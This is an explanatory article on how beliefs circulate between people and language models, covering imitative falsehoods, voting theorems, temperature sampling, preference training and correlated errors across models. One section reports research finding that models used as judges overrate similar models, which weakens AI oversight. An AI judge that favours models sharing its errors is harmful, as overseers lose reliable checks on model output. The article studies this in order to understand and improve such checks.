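# When feedback between people and AI corrects false beliefs and when it amplifies them

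## What is a belief loop between people and AI?

A belief loop is the cycle in which AI models learn from people's beliefs, influence those beliefs, and learn from the result. The models are large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train them on huge amounts of text so that they can answer questions in ordinary language, and much of that text records what its writers believed. People who read the answers sometimes change their minds or become surer of what they already thought, and some of them then write posts, articles and reviews that developers collect for the next model. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) compares this cycle to an echo chamber.

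Encyclopaedias and newspapers have also taken in the public's beliefs and passed them back. Language models do this in private conversations about personal matters, with a great many people at once. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) says that about a third of US adults reported using AI for health information or advice as of March 2026. The loop can carry true beliefs as well as false ones. Whether it reduces or increases people's errors depends on what kind of errors enter it and whether anything outside the loop checks them.

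### One misconception on its way round

Cracking your knuckles probably does not cause arthritis, though many people believe it does. According to Arthritis UK's *Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?* (2025), Donald Unger, a Californian doctor, cracked the knuckles of his left hand at least twice a day for decades and left his right hand alone. X-rays then showed no arthritis in the left hand and no difference between the two. One man's case proves little, but *Knuckle cracking and hand osteoarthritis* (2011), which used X-rays of 215 people aged 50 to 89, also found no link between the disease and how often or how long people had cracked their knuckles.

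The belief survives anyway. A doctor quoted by Tufts Medicine, an American hospital group, calls it "an old mothers' tale to get kids to stop." Children who heard it grow up and repeat it on forums and in advice columns. Even the pages that debunk it contain mistakes. Arthritis UK describes a 1990 study in which knuckle crackers had more hand swelling and a weaker grip, while Tufts Medicine, apparently describing the same study, says the people who did not crack their knuckles had more swelling. Both accounts are on the web, where a model can learn from them.

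During training, a model adjusts itself to predict the words in its text. If many pages that mention cracked knuckles go on to mention arthritis, "arthritis" becomes a likely continuation. When Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked GPT-3, an early model, about knuckle cracking, it answered that people who crack their knuckles a lot may develop arthritis, although the X-ray study had been published ten years earlier. Their paper, *TruthfulQA*, calls such an answer an imitative falsehood, a false statement that the training text itself makes likely. It contrasts this with an arithmetic error, GPT-3's answer of 14812 when multiplying 1241 by 123. A model that learns its text better should make fewer multiplication errors, but it may repeat the knuckle myth more faithfully. GPT-3 is a poor guide to how current models would answer, but it shows the effect of learning to predict text more clearly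 because it had little later training.

The belief then returns to people through the model's answers. A father asks a model about his daughter's knuckles, and it fluently confirms the belief, which he repeats to her and to a parenting forum. A wellness site drafts an article with the same model's help. The forum post and the article later become training data. Someone who then encounters the belief in a family saying, on a website and in a model's answer may think it has three independent sources when it has only one.

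Model output ends up in what people write and say. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gathers several estimates, including one that a language model had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, the main index of medical research. Words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", also became more common in podcasts and academic talks after its release. Adopting a word is a much smaller change than adopting a belief, so these figures show only that model output can get back into training text.

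### How beliefs travel, and how fast

Beliefs pass between people and models by four routes: training text, human ratings, retrieved documents and conversation.

Training text is the slowest route. A developer stops collecting text at a cutoff date, trains and tests the model, and releases it some months later. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* has training data up to January 2026 and was released on 9 June; its *Claude Fable 5.1* has training data up to June 2026 and was released on 1 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has a cutoff of 30 April 2026, and Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports its debut on 3 September. So a newly written page waits roughly two to five months, and often longer, before it can affect answers by this route. The full loop, from one model's answers to people's writing to a later model's answers, takes longer still. Fable 5.1's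 data ends in the month Fable 5 came out, so people had at most three weeks to write text influenced by Fable 5 that could help train Fable 5.1.

Old beliefs also persist in training text. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) points out that outdated medical information is more plentiful than new findings, and that models can favour whatever is most plentiful. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) examined Dolma, an openly published training collection, and estimated that 31% of the documents taking a side on whether vaccines cause autism supported the debunked claim that they do.

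After a model has learned from text, developers have people compare or score its answers, then train it further towards the kind of answer that scores well. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026), the training mix for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may also include user data from feedback. A rating records what the rater liked, so a rater who believes the knuckle story may mark down an answer that denies it, and training then spreads that preference to everyone who uses the model. Models' frequent use of "delve" seems to come from human ratings rather than the training text, according to research reviewed in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* Ratings have no effect until the developer trains the model again, which delays their effect by weeks or months. For example, Fable 5.1 came twelve weeks after Fable 5.

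In retrieval, an AI system looks up documents when someone asks a question and bases its answer on them. OpenAI lists web search among GPT-6 Astra's tools, and Google now places AI summaries above its search results. A page can influence such answers as soon as a search engine has indexed it, which may take hours or days. A correction can reach answers just as fast. A page also soon loses its influence on retrieval after its owner takes it down, but its influence on a model that has already trained on it does not fade so quickly. However, DeVerna and colleagues warn that a system which draws on many sources at once will not necessarily put reliable medical evidence first.

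In a conversation, a person and a model can influence each other within seconds. Someone who asks which cream will prevent the arthritis they are bound to get from cracking their knuckles is also telling the model that they believe knuckle cracking causes arthritis. A good doctor would address that belief before discussing creams. Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) found in *MedRedFlag* that models often fail to do this, even when they have detected the false premise. The model's influence on the user can outlast the conversation, but the user's influence on the model normally ends with it, unless the product stores notes for next time or the company trains on the exchange, which Anthropic may do where users permit it.

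### Random error, systematic error and the means of telling them apart

Suppose five people lift a 10 kg parcel and guess that it weighs 7, 9, 10, 11 and 13 kg. Four of them are wrong, but the average is exactly 10. Their mistakes are random error, which differs from person to person and tends to cancel out in an average. Now suppose a label on the parcel wrongly reads 16 kg and raises every guess by 3 kg. The guesses become 10, 12, 13, 14 and 16, and the average is 13. The only correct guess is now the lowest and looks like an outlier. The label has introduced systematic error, or bias, which shifts guesses in the same direction and so remains after averaging. Adding guesses from another thousand people who read the same label would only make the average of 13 steadier.

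The knuckle story is like the label example. Parents who dislike the noise have a reason to tell children that cracking does harm, and nobody has a matching reason to tell them that it protects the joints. People's mistakes are therefore correlated, meaning they tend to occur on the same questions and in the same direction. We can use simple algebra to work out how much averaging helps when errors are partly correlated, and this determines much of what a model can gain from reading millions of people.

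An independent judgement is one that a person forms without seeing the other judgements it will be combined with. If the five guessers write their numbers down in separate rooms, a loud guesser cannot sway the rest, but the label can still influence all of them. Similarly, two people who have never met can judge independently and still give the same wrong answer about knuckles because their parents told them the same thing.

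Ground truth exposes systematic errors. It is the actual fact of the matter, as shown by a proof, measurement or outcome that does not depend on anyone's opinion, such as the reading on an accurate scale for the parcel or X-rays for knuckles. But a single measurement can go unused, as the 2011 study apparently did in GPT-3's answer. An anchor is any process that repeatedly brings ground truth into the loop, such as a run of experiments whose results developers use to test each new model, or a series of forecasts that are later checked against what happened.

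### What counts as correcting a belief

A model corrects people when their beliefs end up closer to the truth than they would have without it, and amplifies error when their beliefs end up further away. This comparison is easy to confuse with two others.

A woman thinks there is a 70% chance that her habit will give her arthritis. After asking a model, she lowers her estimate to 40%, which is an improvement. But if she would otherwise have asked a pharmacist and come away at 20%, the model has done harm compared with what would have happened without it. If all the X-ray evidence, properly weighed, would justify no more than 5%, the pharmacist's answer is better than the model's, but neither makes full use of the evidence.

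Researchers can measure the earlier belief by asking people before and after they use the model, but the difference also includes whatever people learned from other sources. The no-model standard isolates the model's own effect but needs a comparison group. The best use of all evidence shows how much improvement was available. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines the last two standards in its theory. It measures how far a population's belief lies from the average of everything its members privately observed, both with an AI system and without one. That average is the best estimate the evidence allows, though it can still miss the truth if the observations were unlucky or few.

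Outside an experiment, it can be impossible to compare what someone did after using a model with what they would have done without it. DeVerna and colleagues recount the case of a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet, replaced table salt with sodium bromide, and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors could not recover the conversation, so they never learned exactly what ChatGPT's responses had been. Nobody can know what he would have done without them.

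Agreement is a poor substitute for any of these standards. If a thousand people whose beliefs about knuckles range from 5% to 95% all talk to the same model and settle on 60%, they agree far more than before, but those who started at 5% now have a worse answer. Similarly, a rise in confidence alone shows neither correction nor amplification, because it brings someone closer to the truth if the belief is true and takes them further from it if the belief is false.

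### The two positions

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues*, ask whether generative AI improves public understanding on subjects where misconceptions are common. *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Models in Responding to Common Misconceptions* cites an American study in which more than 94% of participants held at least one medical misconception. Optimists expect AI to help because a model pools knowledge that no individual has. A parent who repeats the knuckle story has probably never seen a study of it, while a model may have been trained on the study and the debunking pages as well as the folklore. Models can often identify health myths and explain what is wrong with them, though with notable errors, according to *Generative AI and health misinformation*. They also answer in plain language at any hour,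 and people can ask them questions they would be embarrassed to ask a doctor. If most mistakes are random, pooling removes them, the people who get better answers write better text, and the next model learns from that text. Acemoglu and colleagues find serious problems with such systems, but they accept that a central aggregator, which combines many people's beliefs into one answer and gives it back to them, can in principle improve decisions.

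Pessimists think that the mistakes that matter most are the ones people share, and that these gain authority when a model repeats them. Pooling does not remove them. DeVerna and colleagues warn that fluent prose makes them more convincing, since users may mistake polish for reliability. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) reports that models perpetuate myths about autism more than people do. Qiu and colleagues add that users tend to see a model as an objective third party, although part of what it tells them repeats what they and others like them have already said. Treating this repetition as new evidence is double counting, and when model and users both do it repeatedly, confidence can grow without anyone having learned anything. This can end in lock-in, a state in which a group holds a belief so firmly that contrary evidence no longer changes it. Qiu and colleagues prove that lock-in happens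 in their mathematical model once mutual trust passes a certain level. They also name opposing forces that their model leaves out, including fact-checking by people and abilities that AI systems acquire without learning from humans, but they leave open how strong those forces are.

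## Does learning from many people's text average out their mistakes?

Guesses about a parcel's weight can be averaged, but many beliefs are answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. For these, a majority vote takes the place of an average. The optimistic case for language models starts from a theorem about voting that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785.

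### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem is about a group that decides by majority vote between two answers, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely than a smaller one to reach a correct majority (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties), and this probability approaches 100% as the group grows.

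Take three voters who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. For 101 voters, we add up the probabilities of every result from 51 correct votes to 101:

P(correct majority) = Σ C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101−k), for k from 51 to 101

Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. The sum is about 98%, although no voter knows more than before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. As the number of votes grows, the share that are correct settles near 60% and becomes less and less likely to fall below half.

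Questions put to a language model often have more than two possible answers, which makes it easier for the correct one to win. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* describes an extension by List and Goodin in which voters can choose the correct answer less than half the time, as long as each is more likely to choose it than any particular wrong answer. Suppose there are four options, and each voter picks the correct one 40% of the time and each wrong one 20% of the time. Although most voters are wrong, the correct answer gets the most votes in about 99% of groups of 101.

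### How a language model can act as a vote

If 60% of the people who write about a question answer "no" and 40% answer "yes", a model that has learned to predict their text perfectly gives "no" a probability of 60%.

The software that runs the model then picks an answer using a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, it draws at random in the learned proportions, so four answers in ten are "yes". At a lower temperature T, it first raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 100%. At T = 0.1, the power is 10, so the odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour of "no" become 1.5¹⁰ to 1, or about 58 to 1, and the model answers "no" 98% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most common answer approaches 100%, so the result is in effect a vote among the people who wrote the text.

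Such a vote could remove some well-known falsehoods. If each Dolma document that takes a side on whether vaccines cause autism counted as one vote, lowering the sampling temperature to 0.1 would cut the false answer from 31% of replies to about 0.03%.

However, models choose words (or parts of words) one at a time, and *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that lowering the temperature at each word is not the same as sharpening the probabilities of whole answers. Suppose 40% of writers answer the knuckle question with "No", 15% with "It doesn't", 25% with "It does" and 20% with "It can". Then 55% are right. But 60% of answers begin with "It", so a model at a temperature near zero starts with "It", continues with "does", and gives the wrong answer. So the comparison with a vote is only approximate for answers longer than a word.

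### Outperforming the experts

A vote can produce better answers than any of the voters would give alone. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when this happens to a model trained only to imitate. They call the people who produce the training data experts, however little those people know, and assume that a randomly chosen expert answers each question. With k experts, a perfect imitator learns the average of their answers:

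f̄(y|x) = (1/k) × [f₁(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x)]

Here f₁(y|x) is the probability that the first expert gives answer y to question x. At a temperature of 1, the model's expected score is the average of the experts' scores, so under these assumptions plain imitation never beats the best expert. Zhang and colleagues prove that lowering the temperature enough makes the model beat the best expert exactly when the most common answers score higher across all the questions than that expert does.

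Their simplest case has a single expert who knows the right answer but sometimes answers at random:

f_ρ(y|x) = ρ/|Y| + (1 − ρ) × f*(y|x)

In this formula, ρ is the share of random answers, |Y| is the number of possible answers, and f* is a perfect expert. Suppose a chess player has ten legal moves, one of them best, and moves at random half the time. The player makes the best move 55% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Random play adds the same 5% to every move, so it cannot change which move is most common. A model at a temperature near zero therefore always plays the best move, even though it was trained only on the games of a player who misses it 45% of the time. The proof for several experts is similar. If five experts each know a different subject and guess at random among ten options in the others, the correct answer to a question in any of the five subjects has a probability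 of 28% and each wrong answer 8%.

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess. They trained small models on games from the chess site Lichess, which the models saw only as text, with no board and no rules. One model learned from players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300 and a third from players up to 1500, where higher ratings mean stronger players. They then rated the models by playing them against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500. These two models passed their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model capped at 1500 did not pass its cap.

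Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. In the games of the model capped at 1000, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. We would expect this if weak players play sensibly until they blunder, and each blunders differently. To explain why one model failed, Zhang and colleagues point to their finding that players' moves varied less in the data with the higher caps. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random slips, but that a player rated 1500 is not simply a stronger player who makes random slips. This explanation is plausible but not established, because there were only three models to compare. They also point out that a model's ability to remove errors is not evidence that it can find solutions that human experts can't.

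### Choosing sources and combining what they know

Voting is only one way a model can outperform its sources. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three: removing noise, choosing the source that knows the answer, and combining facts spread across several sources. To make sure no model had learned the facts beforehand, the researchers invented a world of about 25,000 people, places and other things, linked by 54,500 facts. They then trained language models on paragraphs that simulated experts wrote about this world.

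In a test of noise removal, each of 100 experts had a random 20% of the facts and a false belief in place of each of the rest. On a typical question, about 20 experts gave the right name, and the other 80 split their votes among many wrong ones. A model trained on these experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but only about 20% at a temperature of 1.

Real mistakes are seldom so scattered, as Abreu and colleagues acknowledge: people who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions. A model can still do well if those who know a subject write most of the text about it. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of medical questions correctly, and a doctor does the reverse. Each is right 60% of the time overall. If each writes 90% of the text on their own subject, a model that imitates the text is right 84% of the time (0.9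 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3), even at a temperature of 1. If they write equally about both subjects, it is right only 60% of the time. Abreu and colleagues prove that for two experts a and b, a model that imitates them can beat both only if

E[(r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b)] > 0

Here E is the average over questions, r is the quality of an expert's answer to a question, and g is the expert's share of the text on that question. In words, experts have to write more where they know more. In the experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in particular topics. With enough experts who mostly kept to the topics they knew, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. Accuracy fell as they wrote more about other topics.

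On the web, this condition can fail because there are few experts. A rheumatologist probably writes more about knuckles than a typical parent, but if 100 rheumatologists write ten pages each and 10,000 parents write one each, the parents produce ten times as much text.

In the last set of experiments, the model answered questions that needed facts from two experts. One expert might know where a person died, and another who governs that place, but nobody had written down the combined answer. The model answered 34% of these questions correctly, against 20% for a simple guessing rule. Stating the single facts in more varied wording raised this to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%. These results matter to optimists because voting can't produce an answer that nobody has given. But Abreu and colleagues gave the experts no false beliefs in these experiments.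 If one of the two facts had been a common misconception, the model might have combined it with the other just as readily.

### When the most common answer is wrong

Low-temperature sampling favors a model's more probable answers, whether or not they are true. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) includes a short proof about choosing between a correct answer and an incorrect one by majority vote over many samples from a model. As the number of samples grows, the probability that the correct answer wins approaches 100% if the model gives it more often than the incorrect one, and 0% if it gives it less often. The table applies the temperature formula to a question with two possible answers.

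| Temperature | Wrong replies if 40% of sources are wrong | Wrong replies if 55% of sources are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 88% |
| 0.05 | 0.03% | 98% |
| 0.01 | almost 0% | almost 100% |

In the 55% case, someone who reads the sources would see that people disagree and might look further, but someone who asks the model at a low temperature gets the same wrong answer every time.

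Condorcet's theorem has the same weakness. If each of 101 voters is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time, and adding voters lowers that further. Dietrich and Spiekermann accept that people are right more often than not across all the questions they face, but show that this is not enough for the theorem to hold, because voters who never speak to each other can still be misled by the same evidence. Suppose the evidence is good on 80% of questions, where each voter is right 70% of the time, and misleading on the other 20%, where each is right 30% of the time. An individual is then right 62% of the time overall. A very large group is right on nearly all the questions with good evidence and wrong on nearly all the others, so its accuracy levels off near 80%. Voting therefore raises accuracy well above an individual's on average, but lowers it from 30% to almost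 zero on the questions where the evidence is misleading.

Copying does similar damage. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a result about groups in which each voter either follows an opinion leader or votes independently. If voters are right 60% of the time when voting independently, a large group stays reliable only if each voter's chance of following the leader is below one in six (1 − 1/(2 × 0.6)). Above that level, the group is wrong whenever the leader is. A model that many writers consult could become such a leader for the next model's training text.

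A model might still do better than a vote if true answers were easier to learn than false ones. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, with all possible errors sharing the rest. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would have given it 50%. When the errors all followed one false rule, the correct solution got about 49%. In a version where 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model rated the false solution as likelier in 72% of comparisons, and when 80% did, in 90%. Truth therefore had a modest advantage over random mistakes but almost none over consistent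 ones, and the knuckle story is a consistent one. Krestnikov's models were much smaller than commercial models, about which he makes no claims.

Voting among a single model's answers has also had mixed results. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, had two small models answer each of 198 graduate-level science questions 64 times and took each model's most common answer. Average accuracy rose from 34% to 37% for one model and from 27% to 31% for the other. But voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 57% of the questions for the first model and on 66% for the second. The averages rose because large gains on a few questions outweighed losses on many. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) likewise found that voting helps on easy questions and makes no difference or does harm on hard ones. Adding different models to the vote may not fix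 this, since they often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored lower than the best single model.

### What later training changes

The later training on people's ratings amounts to another vote, with raters as the voters instead of writers. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive what the standard methods would produce if they worked perfectly:

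π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × p^(1/β)

Here π_ref(y) is the probability of answer y before this training, p is the share of raters who prefer it to the alternative, and β controls how closely the model must stay to its earlier behaviour. Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' vote share to a power between 10 and 100. If two answers were equally likely before training and 80% of raters prefer one of them, the model ends up giving that answer 99.9999% of the time, even with β at 0.1.

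Slocum and colleagues object mainly that this erases minority views, but they note that it also removes noise when raters disagree at random. It can also let a slim majority of raters override a larger, correct majority of writers. Suppose 69% of the writers reject a false claim, but 55% of perhaps a few dozen raters prefer answers that endorse it. With β at 0.1, the formula predicts that the model will give the false claim about 77% of the time.

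Later training can also make a model's confidence a worse guide to whether its sources agreed. Before that training, a model that has not learned the right answer tends to spread its probability over several answers, and software can use this to flag doubtful replies. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to five small open models before and after later training, and counted the wrong answers to which the models gave a probability of at least 95%. These rose 10- to 35-fold, while confident correct answers rose by less. For Mistral-7B, about 4% of confident answers were wrong before later training and about 25% afterwards. Asking again helped little, because the trained models kept repeating the same false answer in 68% of the cases where they were confidently wrong.

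Training can do more than reinforce the most common answer when the reward comes from ground truth, such as the answer key to a mathematics problem. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compared training a model towards the outputs it was already most likely to produce with training it to match correct answers. On a standard set of problems, one small model scored 67% after training on correct answers. Training on its own most likely outputs gave a score of 64% at best, which fell to 20% as training continued, partly because the most likely texts are very short. Training on correct answers had a clear advantage on harder competition problems, where the model's most likely answer is more often wrong.

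Researchers disagree about how far such rewards can take a model beyond its sources. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) compared public models before and after later training on tasks that require several steps and tools. It found that the training made them more consistent but narrowed the range of problems they could solve when given many attempts. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that rewards can teach behaviour that was almost absent before, if the rewards are correct and frequent enough to guide the model along the way. These findings are compatible, because a model rewarded only for a correct final answer learns nothing from a solution it never tries. With the right rewards, a model could learn to reject a misconception found in most of its sources, as long as the people who supply the rewards don't hold it too.

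## What happens when people and models share the same mistakes?

Someone who doubts a model's answer about knuckle cracking can ask a second model and then a third. By the reasoning behind Condorcet's jury theorem, three matching answers are stronger evidence than one if the models err independently. If all three learned the same folklore, the second and third answers add almost nothing. Most real cases lie in between, and the more correlated the models' errors are, the less evidence each extra answer adds.

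### How correlation limits averaging

Suppose the people who guessed the parcel's weight go on to guess the weights of hundreds of parcels, and each parcel has a label that is wrong by a different amount. Every guess is then off for two reasons: the label, which misleads everyone equally, and the guesser's own slip. Let s² be the variance of one person's errors, which is the average squared error if the errors average zero. The correlation between two people's errors, r, is the share of this variance that comes from the labels. Averaging n guesses divides the personal part by n but leaves the labels' part as it was:

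variance of the average = s² × [r + (1 − r)/n]

Fully independent judges would do better. The average of m of them has a variance of s²/m, and setting the two expressions equal shows how many independent judges the n correlated ones are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

At r = 0.77, three judges count as 3/2.54, or about 1.2, independent judges, and a hundred count as 100/77.23, or about 1.3. Adding more judges can never raise this count above 1/r. The average of three such judges has a typical error only 8% smaller than a single judge's, whereas averaging three independent judges would cut it by 42%. Any bias that is the same on every question adds to this error.

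### Three models and 568 forecasts

The figure of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026). Spiro tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Each model estimated the probability of "yes", and its error was that probability minus the outcome, with yes as 1 and no as 0. The errors of the three pairs of models correlated at 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, which average 0.77. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Because the models might have learned some outcomes in training, Spiro repeated the analysis without the 154 questions on which all three were right and almost certain. The average correlation was then 0.78.

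Spiro concludes that the three models amount to one forecaster with some noise, and notes that people's errors usually correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3. But part of the models' correlation arises because nobody can fully foresee the events. If two people independently give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, their errors are identical on every toss, although neither has made a mistake. The models' error correlation of 0.77 is therefore a good guide to how little averaging their forecasts helps, but it overstates how many misconceptions they share.

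In the second study, Spiro looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. The study used 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the community's forecast just before that November with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. The community had tended to move towards the models' answers (a correlation of 0.20), but it had also moved towards what eventually happened. Once Spiro allowed for this, the estimate of the models' separate influence was 0.023, too small to distinguish from zero. With an influence of that size, if the community's forecast was 40% and the models' forecast was 70%, the community would move about 0.7 points towards the models' forecast.

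This is weak evidence that no transfer took place. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and Spiro estimates that it would have needed about 500 questions. The later forecasts came only about two months after ChatGPT's release, when the models Spiro used to represent AI opinion did not yet exist. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to a chatbot, since their average squared error was 0.084, against 0.161 for the best of the three models.

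In the third study, Spiro sorted questions into five categories and compared the models' average bias in each with the community's. The two patterns correlated at 0.87 on questions resolved before ChatGPT and at −0.28 on later ones. On the earlier technology questions, both people and models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 25 points. Spiro infers that the models inherited biases people already had, which would fit a belief loop whose errors begin with people. But a correlation across only five categories can shift easily, and the change was not statistically significant. The technology category had just 16 questions before ChatGPT and 8 after. People and models also answered the same questions, so if a few widely expected products happened to arrive late, both would look too optimistic about technology even if neither was biased.

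Another comparison suggests that people's and models' errors overlap only partly. *TimeSeek* (2026) compared ten models with prediction markets, where people bet on events, and found correlations of 0.19 to 0.41 between the sizes of their errors. When Claude strongly disagreed with a market, Claude was more accurate 81% of the time if the market put the odds near even, but only 20% of the time if the market was confident. So a model can correct people when they are unsure, but its disagreement is a poor reason to abandon a confident market forecast.

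### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of unforeseeable events and show whether two models made the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used published answers from two large collections of test results. In the first, 71 models each answered 14,042 questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In the second, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

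Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 CVs for 30 jobs, and simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms used a variety of models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. Independent rankings would have left out fewer than 1%. Some of those applicants may have suited none of the jobs, but the simulation shows that firms using different models can still reject the same people.

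More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that allows for the agreement we would expect from accuracy alone:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree about 65% of the time, mostly because both were right. If they instead agree 80% of the time, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.4. Goel and colleagues calculated similarity from the probabilities that models gave to each option, rather than just their final choices. They divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy, compared each model with models from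 other developers in the same band, and found that similarity rose with accuracy.

They also found that models score similar models too highly. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Across nine models used as judges, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received averaged 0.84. It fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. If developers use such scores to choose training data, the next model can pick up mistakes that the judge shares with the model it scored.

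Newer models also share mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which answer was better in each of 400 pairs. The three were right about 92% of the time on average, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Errors in the answer key may explain part of this overlap. If 4% of the key's labels were wrong, two models that were truly right 96% of the time and erred independently would appear to be right 92% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels barely changed the correlation among weaker models, but those models made so many errors of their own that a few wrong labels would have little effect.

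Earlier work shows that this concern is realistic. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and the test was at fault in six of them. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked the answer key for a set of rough numerical estimates, and removing the suspect items changed the models' average errors by only about 5%.

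The table applies the formula for the effective number to several of these measurements and to one from *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026), which analysed seven older models' answers to 555 multiple-choice questions.

| Source | Judges | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro | 3 models, forecasts | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 leading models, comparing answers | 0.56 | 1.4 |
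| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small models with 2 prompts each, comparing answers | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 15 small models, numerical estimates | 0.64–0.67 | about 1.5 |
| Nee and colleagues | 7 models, multiple choice | 0.29 | 2.6 |

The average correlation between models' errors can also understate how often every model fails on the same question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on a standard set of mathematics problems. Of the 330 problems that every model attempted, all 67 models failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have scored above 94.8% on these 330 problems.

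### Why models from different companies err alike

Researchers have proposed several causes, and the most obvious is shared training text. Companies train their models on much of the same public internet, so a misconception common there can reach every model. Spiro suggests this but did not try to separate it from other causes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) offer some indirect support in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. They asked a model the same questions several times before it had any training beyond this initial stage, and its errors already correlated at 0.36 between runs.

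Models may also share mistakes because their later training is similar. Begin and colleagues used the Tulu 3 models, whose developers published versions from before and after training on preferences between answers. On questions about common misconceptions, that training made repeated runs of the same model more alike, raising the correlation between them from 0.56 to 0.80 for a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for a larger one. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%. But the experiment compared each model only with itself, so it doesn't show whether such training makes different companies' models more alike. When Hossain and colleagues gave three small models from different developers further training on preferences, the average error correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. Their training was very brief, so this result doesn't settle the question either.

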